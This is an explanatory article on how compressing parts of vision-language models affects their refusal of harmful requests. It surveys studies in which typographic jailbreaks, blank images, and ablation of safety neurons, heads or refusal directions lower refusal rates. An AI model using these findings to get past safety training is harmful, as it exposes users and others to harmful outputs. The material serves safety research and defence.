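# Does compressing the vision pathway or the language backbone do more harm to multimodal safety?

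## What are the parts of a vision-language model, and what does compressing each one mean?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text. Most open vision-language models join two separately pretrained networks, an image encoder and a language model, here called the language backbone. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A much smaller network, the projector, maps these vectors into the backbone's input space, and the backbone generates the answer from them and the user's text. The encoder, the projector and the vectors they produce make up the vision pathway.

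Vision-language models have billions of weights, and running one at full precision takes an expensive graphics card. People who deploy them therefore often compress them by storing the weights with fewer bits, setting some weights to zero, or passing fewer image vectors to the backbone. They usually check the compressed model on captioning or question answering. But developers also train these models to decline harmful requests, and a compressed model that still captions well may decline them less reliably. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* that developers mostly do this safety training at high precision. The compressed model that people use is therefore usually not safety-trained in its final form. Engineers can compress each part separately, so the damage to refusal may depend on which part they compress.

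### One image and one question

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its parts are simple and compression researchers often use it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an image encoder called CLIP, a two-layer projector and the language model Vicuna-7B. Far stronger models exist now, but the layout is still in use. According to *CoVeR* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B has the same three kinds of parts.

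Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bedroom and asks what is on the bed. The software makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can use information from every other patch to do so, so the vector for one corner of a pillow also carries some information about the bed around it. The encoder outputs a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns.

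The projector then converts each row separately. It computes

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ takes the 1,024 numbers to 4,096, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, W₂ takes 4,096 numbers to another 4,096, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. The layer sizes come from the LLaVA-1.5 set-up that Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, used. Multiplying them out gives about 4.2 million weights in W₁ and 16.8 million in W₂. The result is 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and these are the visual tokens.

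Meanwhile, the backbone's software splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. It places the visual tokens before the text tokens and feeds the sequence to the backbone. If there are 24 text tokens, the backbone receives 600 vectors, 96% of them from the image. Its layers update each vector using the ones before it, and it predicts the first word of the answer from the last vector. It then adds that word to the sequence and repeats the process to predict the next one.

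| Part | In LLaVA-1.5-7B | Input | Output | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 336 × 336 pixels | 576 × 1,024 | about 4.3% |
| Projector | two-layer network | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | about 0.3% |
| Language backbone | Vicuna-7B | 576 visual tokens plus the text tokens | text, one token at a time | about 95% |

*Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models* (Das, La and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoder's share. The projector's share follows from the multiplication above.

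Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, note that the visual tokens leaving the projector match nothing meaningful in the backbone's vocabulary. The tokens do keep their place in the picture, though. In photographs with one small object, the researchers overwrote the tokens at the object's position and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of its description in 72% of the cases where it had previously named it. Overwriting a similar number of tokens at random did less damage. So losing a few dozen tokens can remove one object from the picture and leave the rest more or less intact.

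The projector's job seems to be much cruder. Gröger and colleagues found that training it on 10 to 20% of the usual caption data gave most of the benefit. They also trained two projectors from the same starting weights on different caption collections, and averaging the two gave a projector that scored better overall than either. They conclude that the projector only needs to put image vectors somewhere in the region that the backbone can use, and that many settings of the weights will do. But when the two projectors started from different random weights, averaging them reduced the captioning score from about 80 to 0.7. All of these results come from captioning and question answering, so they don't show whether projectors that are equally good for captions are also equally good for refusals.

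### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list, so that the computer can store a position on the list in place of the full number. With b bits the list has 2ᵇ entries: 16 entries for 4 bits, 4 entries for 2 bits. In the uniform version the entries are evenly spaced between the smallest weight m and the largest weight M. The spacing is

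Δ = (M − m) / (2ᵇ − 1)

and a weight w becomes

Q(w) = m + Δ × round((w − m) / Δ).

The weights −0.60, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.90 span a range of 1.5, so the spacing between levels is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.5 with 2 bits.

| Original weight | After 4-bit rounding | After 2-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At 4 bits, no weight moves by more than 0.03. The error is at most half the spacing, a bound that *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) also gives for weights inside the range. At 2 bits, the third weight changes sign and becomes identical to the second, so the network can no longer use the difference between them.

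A single extreme value can do the same at 4 bits. If the last weight were 9.00 instead of 0.90, the spacing would grow to 0.64 and both middle weights would be rounded to 0.04. Practical methods therefore typically split a layer's weights into groups of 32 to 128 and give each group its own range, as Basta (2026) explains in *Towards Green AI*.

Three methods with better rounding rules come up constantly in the experiments:

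- GPTQ, which *GPTQ* (2022) introduced, rounds the weights of a layer one after another and adjusts those still to come so that they cancel the error made so far.
- AWQ, from *AWQ* (2023), runs sample inputs through the model to find the small share of weights that multiply large signals, and rescales those before rounding so that they lose less.
- NF4, from *QLoRA* (2023), keeps 16 levels but spaces them to suit a bell curve, with most of them near zero, where most weights lie.

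A model compressed to 4 bits can lose very little ordinary ability. With AWQ, the score of VILA-7B, another vision-language model, fell from 80.3 to 80.1 on a standard question-answering test and from 62.6 to 61.9 on questions about text in images. Results like these are why 4-bit models are so popular. None of the 11 benchmarks in that comparison measures refusal.

All three methods leave the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs, unchanged. Other methods round the activations too, often to 8 bits. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

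### Setting weights to zero

Weight pruning removes connections. The obvious rule is to zero the smallest weights, and on large language models it works badly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, trace the problem to a handful of internal features that run about 100 times larger than the others. A small weight attached to one of those features can matter more than a large weight attached to a quiet one. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight as

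S = |W| × ‖X‖₂

where |W| is the weight's size and ‖X‖₂ is the norm (the overall magnitude) of the input that the weight multiplies, which they measure on sample text.

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, whose inputs have norms of 10 and 1. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by its input norm, which gives scores of 2.0 and 0.5. It would therefore remove the second weight, whereas pruning by size would remove the first. Wanda compares weights separately for each output neuron, so at 50% pruning every neuron loses half its incoming weights. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged. On LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, 50% pruning lowered average accuracy on seven language tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with pruning by size.

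The sample inputs used by GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda determine which weights are best preserved. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of ordinary web text, and Das and colleagues used 128 image-and-text pairs from the dataset they later tested on. Neither set was chosen to target harmful requests, so a weight that matters only when the model refuses could get a low score. It would take a safety experiment to find out whether this happens. NF4 uses no sample inputs.

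### What "compressing the vision pathway" can mean

Papers use this phrase, or something close to it, for operations that have little in common.

One way to compress the vision pathway is to quantize or prune the image encoder. The backbone still gets 576 visual tokens, but all of them are slightly inaccurate. Elluru and colleagues did this with 4-bit rounding and with Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity. Methods designed for language models don't necessarily suit an image encoder. For instance, Sun and colleagues found that Wanda's neuron-by-neuron comparison of weights had an advantage in language models but not in image classifiers.

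Another option is to shrink the projector, either by compressing its weights or by using a simpler design. The original LLaVA used a single linear layer as its projector, which would have 4.2 million weights at these sizes instead of 21 million. The saving is trivial next to a backbone of nearly seven billion weights, so the reason to test a compressed projector is to learn how much the model depends on it.

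Visual-token reduction drops some of the visual tokens or merges similar ones, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) keeps 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, and the smallest setting discards 89% of them. The tokens that remain can be perfectly accurate, whereas rounding an encoder's weights keeps every token but can make them less accurate. Token reduction makes the model faster but hardly changes its peak memory use. Some models have a reduction step built in. InternVL3.5-14B merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, so it passes 256 tokens to its backbone instead of 1,024, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

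Methods also differ in where they remove visual tokens. *LLMC+* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into those that remove tokens in the encoder, before the backbone receives any, and those that remove them partway through the backbone, often using the user's question to judge which ones matter. Its comparison of the second group removes tokens at the backbone's fifth layer. By then, the text tokens have already had several layers in which to absorb information from the whole image. Two methods that both keep 64 tokens can therefore give the backbone quite different amounts of image information.

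Das and colleagues note that people who apply GPTQ or AWQ to a vision-language model typically quantize only the language backbone. This is sensible, since the backbone holds about 95% of the weights. The typical "4-bit" vision-language model therefore has a 4-bit backbone, with the encoder and projector at their original precision, so a safety test of such a model tests only backbone compression.

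### Harmful inputs

An image can play different roles in a harmful request. In the simplest case, the harm is all in the text, as when a user asks for help with a fraud and attaches an ordinary photograph of a bank. The request reaches the backbone as text tokens, so the model could refuse it with the vision pathway switched off. In another case, the harm is in the image and the question is neutral, as with a photograph of a dangerous device and the words "How does one make this?" Here the encoder has to recognize the device before the model can identify the request as harmful. A typographic jailbreak is a harmful request written as text inside the image, often accompanied by a harmless-looking prompt. The encoder must preserve the letters well enough for the backbone to read them.

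The distinction matters for compression because damage to the vision pathway can weaken both a model's refusals and its ability to fulfil harmful requests. If the model can no longer recognize the device, it has no basis for refusing, but it also has less information about what the user wants. If it can no longer read the letters in a typographic jailbreak, it will probably neither refuse the request nor fulfil it. Encoder damage gives no such protection against harmful text paired with an ordinary image.

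Elluru and colleagues' test set, VLMSafe-420, contains all three kinds: 226 inputs with harmful text, 150 with harmful images and 44 typographic ones. Because there are only 44 typographic inputs, one changed answer moves that group's score by more than two percentage points. Three larger benchmarks appear often in the literature. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) tests models with typographic versions of 500 harmful questions on ten forbidden topics. MM-SafetyBench (2023) has about 5,000 image-and-text pairs in 13 risk scenarios, with generated pictures, typographic images or both combined. JailBreakV (2024) has 28,000 cases, most of which pair an image with a text jailbreak first developed against language models.

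### Scoring the answers

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model coherently declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test inputs that draw a harmful answer. For an uncompressed model, the two sometimes add up to 100%, but a model can also produce incoherent output that neither refuses nor helps. Elluru and colleagues found that compressed models often produce text that looks like a refusal but makes no sense as a whole. A scorer that only searches for words such as "sorry" would count this text as safe behaviour. They had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade each answer for both safety and coherence.

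Their results for LLaVA-1.6-13B show why incoherent outputs should be counted separately. Before compression, the model refused 39.0% of the harmful inputs and answered the other 61.0%. After Wanda pruning at 50%, it refused only 22.0%, but harmful answers also fell, to 56.1%, because 22.0% of the outputs were now incoherent. On 420 inputs, a drop of five points could be chance, so the safer reading is that harmful answers did not increase. The refusal rate alone would make the pruned model look much more dangerous, when it had lost much of its ability to refuse and some of its general ability to respond.

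A low attack success rate can mislead in the same way, even without compression. Gong and colleagues put their harmful questions to CogVLM, an open vision-language model, as plain text and got harmful answers to 8.2% of them. But the model kept replying that there was no information in the image, and rarely refused. The rate was 87.0% with the typographic versions of the questions.

Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because papers count successes differently. Gong and colleagues try each question five times and count a success if any try works. If a model gave a harmful answer on 30% of single tries, and the tries were independent, its rate under this rule would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real tries are not fully independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the result still can't be compared directly with a single-try rate. Comparing a model with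 its own compressed version under one rule is much more reliable.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Compression could in principle make a model more likely to refuse any request, which would look like an improvement on a test with only harmful inputs. VLMSafe-420 pairs each harmful input with a harmless counterpart, so it could be used to check for over-refusal, but the percentages above cover only harmful requests.

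## Which part of the model decides to refuse?

Most of the evidence points to the language backbone, though researchers have studied it far more than any other part. The backbone is the first part of the model to process the image and the question together. Each of its layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) has two blocks. The attention block contains a few dozen attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately with thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number.

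Researchers look for the source of a refusal in two ways. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones using the numbers at one point in the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the model may not be using it. To test whether the refusal depends on a part of the network, researchers have to ablate that part, by disabling it or overwriting its output, and check whether the model still refuses.

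### A search for safety neurons

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test whether models refuse harmful images with the same neurons they use to refuse harmful text. It covered ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six join an image encoder to an existing language model, and the developers of the other four describe them as natively multimodal.

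Each model has around a million candidate neurons, too many to ablate one by one, so the researchers first trained probes to distinguish harmful requests the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered. They used the model's behaviour as the label because a probe trained on content alone might find neurons that respond to weapons, whether or not the model refuses. The probes narrowed the candidates to about 2,000 per model.

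They then tested the 500 most promising candidate neurons by activation patching. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced one neuron's output with its average output on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to open its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". A neuron passed if its effect was clearly larger than the typical effect of 300 control neurons.

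Networks often have backup neurons that matter only once others stop working, so a single search misses some. The researchers therefore searched three times, fixing the confirmed neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs between rounds. The first round found only 38 to 78% of the final set.

Every image comes with a text query, so Li and colleagues had to separate the effects of the two. For the visual search, they built ViSafe-Detect, which pairs 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images with the same neutral query asking for the steps of the activity shown. Any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the image. For the final tests, they built ViSafe-Eval from 472 harmful intents, with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, noise, an ordinary photo, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out in three styles. They combined each condition with a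 harmful query, the neutral query and an unrelated harmless query, which makes about 11,300 cases per model.

### Refusal follows the words more than the picture

Before any ablation, the ten models had these average refusal rates, in percent:

| Query | No image | Noise | Ordinary photo | Harmful picture | Harmful text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93 | 93 | 95 | 91 | 89 |
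| Neutral | – | – | – | 65 | 88 |
| Unrelated and harmless | 3 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 29 |

When the query itself is harmful, the image makes little difference on average. The refusal rate is still 93% when the image is pure noise. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a compressed encoder could lose most of the picture without weakening refusals of harmful text. The noise was processed by an intact encoder, and a badly rounded one might produce vectors unlike any the backbone was trained on. The image's effect also varies by model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful queries without an image but only 76.9% with a harmful picture, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image than with none.

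When the query is harmless, a harmful picture raises the refusal rate to 18%, but an ordinary photo already raises it to 14%, so most of these refusals can't be a reaction to harm in the picture. The low rate isn't a safety failure, because nothing is wrong with answering a harmless question that comes with an unpleasant image.

The neutral query is the most informative case because the harm is only in the image. The models refused 65% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 88% when it contained the request in writing. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time with the pictures and 89.2% with the written requests. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model reading the words in the image, which then trigger the same refusal mechanism as typed text.

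That explanation is plausible, but two other things probably widen the gap. A model can read what the user wants in a written request but has to guess it from a photograph. The researchers also kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the test favours text.

A model with a high refusal rate here can still be vulnerable to typographic jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 78.8% of the written requests with a neutral query, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, measured an attack success rate of 69% for Qwen2.5-VL on the typographic benchmark FigStep.

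### What happens without the safety neurons

The search found an average of 88 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and four visual safety neurons. The visual search covered more types of neuron than the text search, so a narrower search can't explain why it found fewer.

| | Text safety neurons | Visual safety neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
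| Change in refusal after ablation, harmful query | −43 points (−87 to −8) | +1 point (−1 to +6) |
| Change in refusal after ablation, neutral query and harmful picture | −20 points (−33 to 0) | +5 points (−7 to +24) |

The last row is the most relevant to images. The researchers identified the text neurons using only text, but ablating them also made the models refuse fewer harmful pictures. Some refusals of pictures must therefore depend on the same neurons as refusals of text. Ablating the visual neurons had no consistent effect, and in most models it slightly increased refusals.

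The text neurons are still far from the whole refusal mechanism. After they were ablated, the models refused about 49% of harmful queries, down from 92%, and about 46% of harmful pictures with a neutral query, down from 65%. Roughly 70% of the picture-driven refusals therefore remained, and neither set of neurons accounts for them.

In some models the ablation mainly removed the usual refusal phrases. Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, by searching for stock phrases and by having GPT-4o judge the whole answer. On plain-text harmful queries, the drop in refusals for Qwen3.5-9B was about eleven times larger by phrase search than by GPT-4o's judgement, because the model mostly kept refusing but with different wording. The 43-point average comes from GPT-4o's judgements, so these changes in wording don't inflate it. General ability hardly changed, with scores on a standard knowledge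 test moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models that completed it.

Ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on images from the collection used to find them, but had almost no effect on new images. These neurons therefore probably respond to features of that collection, in which 82.5% of the harmful images came from a single dataset. A search can also find no visual neurons because there is little refusal to trace, as in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused only 5.7% of the harmful search images. But no single neuron passed the test in Gemma-4-31B either, although it refused more than 90% of those images, as measured by phrase search.

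### Five directions against fifty

A signal can be real without belonging to any one neuron. The state of a token inside the backbone is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those numbers. Li and colleagues looked for the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs at one layer, and removed the first k of them from the state h:

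h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k

where each vᵢ is one of the directions, with length 1. If h is (3, 4) and the only direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): the model loses everything along that direction and keeps the rest.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. For harmful images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. Three other Qwen models had the same pattern, and removing 50 directions instead of five lowered their refusal of harmful images by a further 9 to 35 points. The researchers conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions and that visual safety depends on at least 50.

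The contrast is weaker than it looks because removing random directions also makes a model refuse less. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 of them lowered refusal of harmful images by 25 points. After subtracting the random effect, the visual drop grows only from 22 points to 28. The text drop never exceeds the random one by more than 5 points, so the text result is mostly a small effect that doesn't grow much. Li and colleagues tested random directions only on this model. The visual signal still seems more spread out, but "50 or more" is a rough figure from four models.

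Engineers could keep the weights connected to 88 neurons at high precision with almost no extra memory. But if the refusal signal really is spread over dozens of directions, there may be no small set of weights to protect.

### Do text and images share safety neurons?

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) found far more overlap between the neurons involved in processing harmful text and harmful images. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on requests in ten languages, some with the harm mainly in the text and others mainly in the image. In each layer, they took the 3% of feed-forward neurons that most influenced the layer's output during harmful requests and excluded those that were just as prominent on harmless ones. Within one language, the neurons selected for harmful text and those selected for harmful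 images overlapped by about 70 to 80%.

Disabling these neurons raised the attack success rate from 19.6% to 58.4% for harmful text and from 30.7% to 51.2% for harmful images. Disabling randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect, with rates of 20.7% for text and 26.1% for images.

Differences in method may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Shi and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were and tested them only as a group, so their set can include many neurons that respond to harm but do little to cause refusal. Li and colleagues tested each neuron separately and accepted very few. Shared neurons would also explain why ablating Li's text neurons made models refuse fewer harmful images. In both experiments, disabling a small set of chosen neurons reduced refusal of harmful text more than refusal of harmful images.

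### Safety attention heads and what the encoder knows

*Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study that looked for safety in the backbone's attention heads. The researchers trained a separate probe on each head's output just before the model generates its first word. With plenty of training data, more than half of the heads could separate malicious from benign prompts with over 80% accuracy. With as few as two training examples, only a small group still could, and the researchers called these safety heads.

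Disabling 32 of these heads cut the refusal rate by 15% and left general ability almost unchanged. Disabling 32 random heads did much broader damage, and the model began to give irrelevant answers. The 15% figure comes from a search for refusal phrases, so part of the drop could be a change of wording, as in Li's experiment.

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect with fewer heads. They scored each head by how much its removal changed the model's final internal state on harmful prompts, and excluded heads that mattered as much on harmless ones. Disabling the top five raised attack success on prompts that the models had previously refused by an average of 47%, and by 59% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But these models refused very little to begin with, so the heads were supporting a small number of refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 97.9% on MM-SafetyBench.

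Zheng and colleagues also compared the encoder and the backbone directly, which few studies have done. They trained classifiers on activations from LLaVA's image encoder and from its backbone heads, then tested how well each classifier could identify malicious prompts.

| Test set | Image encoder | Backbone heads |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 92.6 to 94.0% | 95.4% |
| VLGuard | 50.0% | 98.4% |

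In the study's version of MM-SafetyBench, malicious and benign prompts differ only in the image, and a classifier using the vision encoder's activations can tell them apart nearly as well as one using the backbone's. In VLGuard, the harm can be in the image or the question, and the same image can appear with both a safe and an unsafe question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its classifier does no better than chance.

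The encoder therefore carries information about harmful images, and damaging it could remove information the backbone needs. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to refuse. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with most of the MM-SafetyBench prompts even though a simple classifier could pick out the malicious ones from its encoder.

### Early layers or middle layers?

Researchers disagree about how deep in the backbone the important layers are. Wang and colleagues found their safety heads mostly in the early layers and argue that models assess safety before they have fully understood the input. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked a few layers at a time and found that attack success rose most when they blocked the middle layers.

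| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Effect of removing a head on the final state | Mostly early |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attack success with layers blocked | 12 to 14 |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Attack success with layers blocked | 16 to 18 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Number of neurons most active on harmful requests | 20 to 30 |

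Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "early". The defence that Wang and colleagues built on their findings uses layer 13 as the safety layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is close to the middle of the model's 32 layers. Their scoring may also favour early heads, because a change in an early layer passes through more layers afterwards and so has more chances to grow.

A deeper reason is that the studies measure different things. The layer where a probe best separates harmful from harmless prompts is often not the layer where an intervention changes the answer. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in the text-only model Llama-3.2-3B, separation was strongest at layer 7 but intervention worked best at layer 10. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the same mismatch in two other language models.

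Recognizing harm and producing a refusal also seem to be separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual text model in which the harm signal was strongest at layer 9. The change in the model's state that accompanies refusal kept growing, from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the harm signal. A model can also recognize harm without refusing. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

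In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found something similar in three vision-language models. They asked harmless questions about images and told the models to abstain when unsure. The models then declined many questions they had answered before, although their internal states still depended on the content of the image. The instruction mainly changed the late layers. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because abstaining from a harmless question isn't the same as refusing a harmful one.

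The evidence best supports the middle layers as the place where recognition of harm starts to affect the answer. Fu's blocking experiment supports this, as does a test on text-only models in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), where removing the harm signal had the most effect at around layers 14 to 18. Removing it at layer 4 lowered Llama-8B's refusal rate only from 94.5% to 89.0%. The later layers then turn that signal into a written refusal, so compression could weaken refusal at either stage.

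### Why ablation is not compression

Li and colleagues intervened only in the backbone, so their results don't rule out a contribution from the encoder or the projector. Testing for one would require intervening in those parts, for example by patching the projector's activations. Their results do show that the backbone has a small set of neurons whose loss would severely weaken refusal, but not whether compression damages those neurons.

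An ablation targets neurons that support refusal and pushes them all the same way. Rounding adds a small error to nearly every weight, regardless of what the weight does. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, and rounding shifts each input's contribution by one unit, up or down at random. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about √4,096, or 64 units. If every error pushed the same way, the total would be off by 4,096 units. Real rounding errors aren't perfectly random, but they are much closer to the random case. A model's refusal behavior can therefore be very fragile under ablation and still persist after 4-bit rounding.

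In Shi's control experiment, disabling random neurons barely changed safety, which supports the same conclusion. But the control is an imperfect stand-in for compression because it left most of the safety neurons untouched, whereas quantizing the backbone slightly changes all of them.

Pruning is closer to ablation because it removes weights completely. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning methods treat safety-related weights as unimportant and remove them, while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The argument is plausible, but the overview reports no measurements on vision-language models.

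How far it holds depends on the method. At 50% pruning, Wanda would leave a safety neuron half of its incoming weights, but it could remove most of the outgoing ones. This could happen if the neuron is nearly silent on the sample text, as it may be on ordinary web text, because all of its outgoing weights would then get low scores. The neuron would still detect harm but could no longer pass the signal on, which is almost the same as ablating it. Adding harmful requests to the sample should raise those scores.

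## What do the image encoder and projector contribute to safety?

The backbone produces the refusal, but it works from the vectors it receives, most of which can come from the vision pathway. In some models, attaching a blank white image is enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The encoder and projector can therefore affect safety even when the image is unrelated to the request.

### A blank image can undo a refusal

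Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three models that combine the CLIP encoder with a Vicuna backbone. They used 1,110 malicious text queries from a dataset called VLSafe. Each query comes with a harmless picture but makes sense without it, so the researchers could replace or remove the picture and leave the request unchanged. These are the percentages of unsafe answers, as judged by another language model:

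| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Query and a written caption of the picture | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Query and a blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Query and the picture with heavy noise | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Query and the original picture | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |

The picture's content hardly matters here. A caption, which gives the backbone much of the same information in words, raises the rate of unsafe answers by less than four points, while a blank image raises it by 55 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The effect was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, where the same model gave unsafe answers to 12.7% without a picture and 21.5% with one.

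LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost all of these queries as plain text, with the same weights, which suggests that the extra training that turns a language model into a vision-language model didn't erode its refusals. Liu and colleagues argue instead that the backbone, Vicuna, learned to refuse from text, and that an image moves its internal state into a region this training didn't cover. When they plotted the state at the last input token, inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs, whatever the image was. The plot is weak evidence by itself, because almost any consistent difference between two kinds of input can produce two clusters.

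Their stronger evidence comes from reversing the shift. They computed

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

where h is the state with the real picture, h_text is the state with the query alone, h_blank is the state with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength. Suppose the three states are (5, 3), (1, 2) and (4, 2). The meaningless image has raised the first number by 3, so with α = 1 the correction subtracts 3 and gives (2, 3). The second number, which depends on what is in the picture, stays the same.

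Applying a separate correction for each query reduced unsafe answers to the original inputs from 61.5% to 3.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.8% to 0.8% in the 13B model. The 7B model's score on a science question-answering test fell from 68.0 to 66.1. The correction also works on blank images, but this is almost guaranteed because, if h is the state with the meaningless image, the formula with α = 1 returns the text-only state. The result with real pictures is more informative because the model became much safer and could still answer questions about them.

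Not all models show this large effect. The ten mostly newer models in the safety-neuron search refused 93% of harmful queries both with no image and with an image of pure noise. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) points out that LLaVA-1.5 inherited its safety mainly from its language model, whereas developers of later models such as Qwen2.5-VL have begun safety training after joining the vision components to the language model. A backbone trained to refuse with images present should be less sensitive to them.

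### Is the refusal mechanism broken or bypassed?

Newer models still refuse less often when part of the harmful content moves from the text into an image. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared text-only and image versions of 972 inputs from MM-SafetyBench. On the unsafe inputs, adding the image lowered GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate from 83.0% to 57.0% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 69.0% to 46.9%. Two judge models agreed that the two versions had the same intent in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs. In the four open models studied further, about 92% of the answers that weren't refusals engaged at least partly with the harmful request, so most failures to refuse didn't come from misunderstanding it.

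The researchers then looked for the refusal mechanism inside the open models. Using text alone, they found the direction in the backbone's state that best separates refused harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmless inputs with images, they pushed the state along this direction until the model refused. They defined the refusal boundary as the typical push needed, measured from the average harmless input.

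| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text only | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The push made the four models refuse 68 to 92% of harmless image inputs. An equal push in the opposite direction made them refuse 0 to 8%, and one at right angles 0 to 18%. So the backbone can still refuse with an image present, and the direction learned from text still controls whether it does. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that image inputs bypass a refusal mechanism that is still intact. They also trained the models to move harmful image inputs across the boundary, which raised the average refusal rate to 99%.

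"Intact" is a little too strong. The researchers had to estimate separate boundaries for text and images because they need pushes of different sizes. Also, pushing a harmless input until the model refuses tests only the last stage, where a signal becomes a refusal, and not whether the backbone recognizes harm as well with an image as without one.

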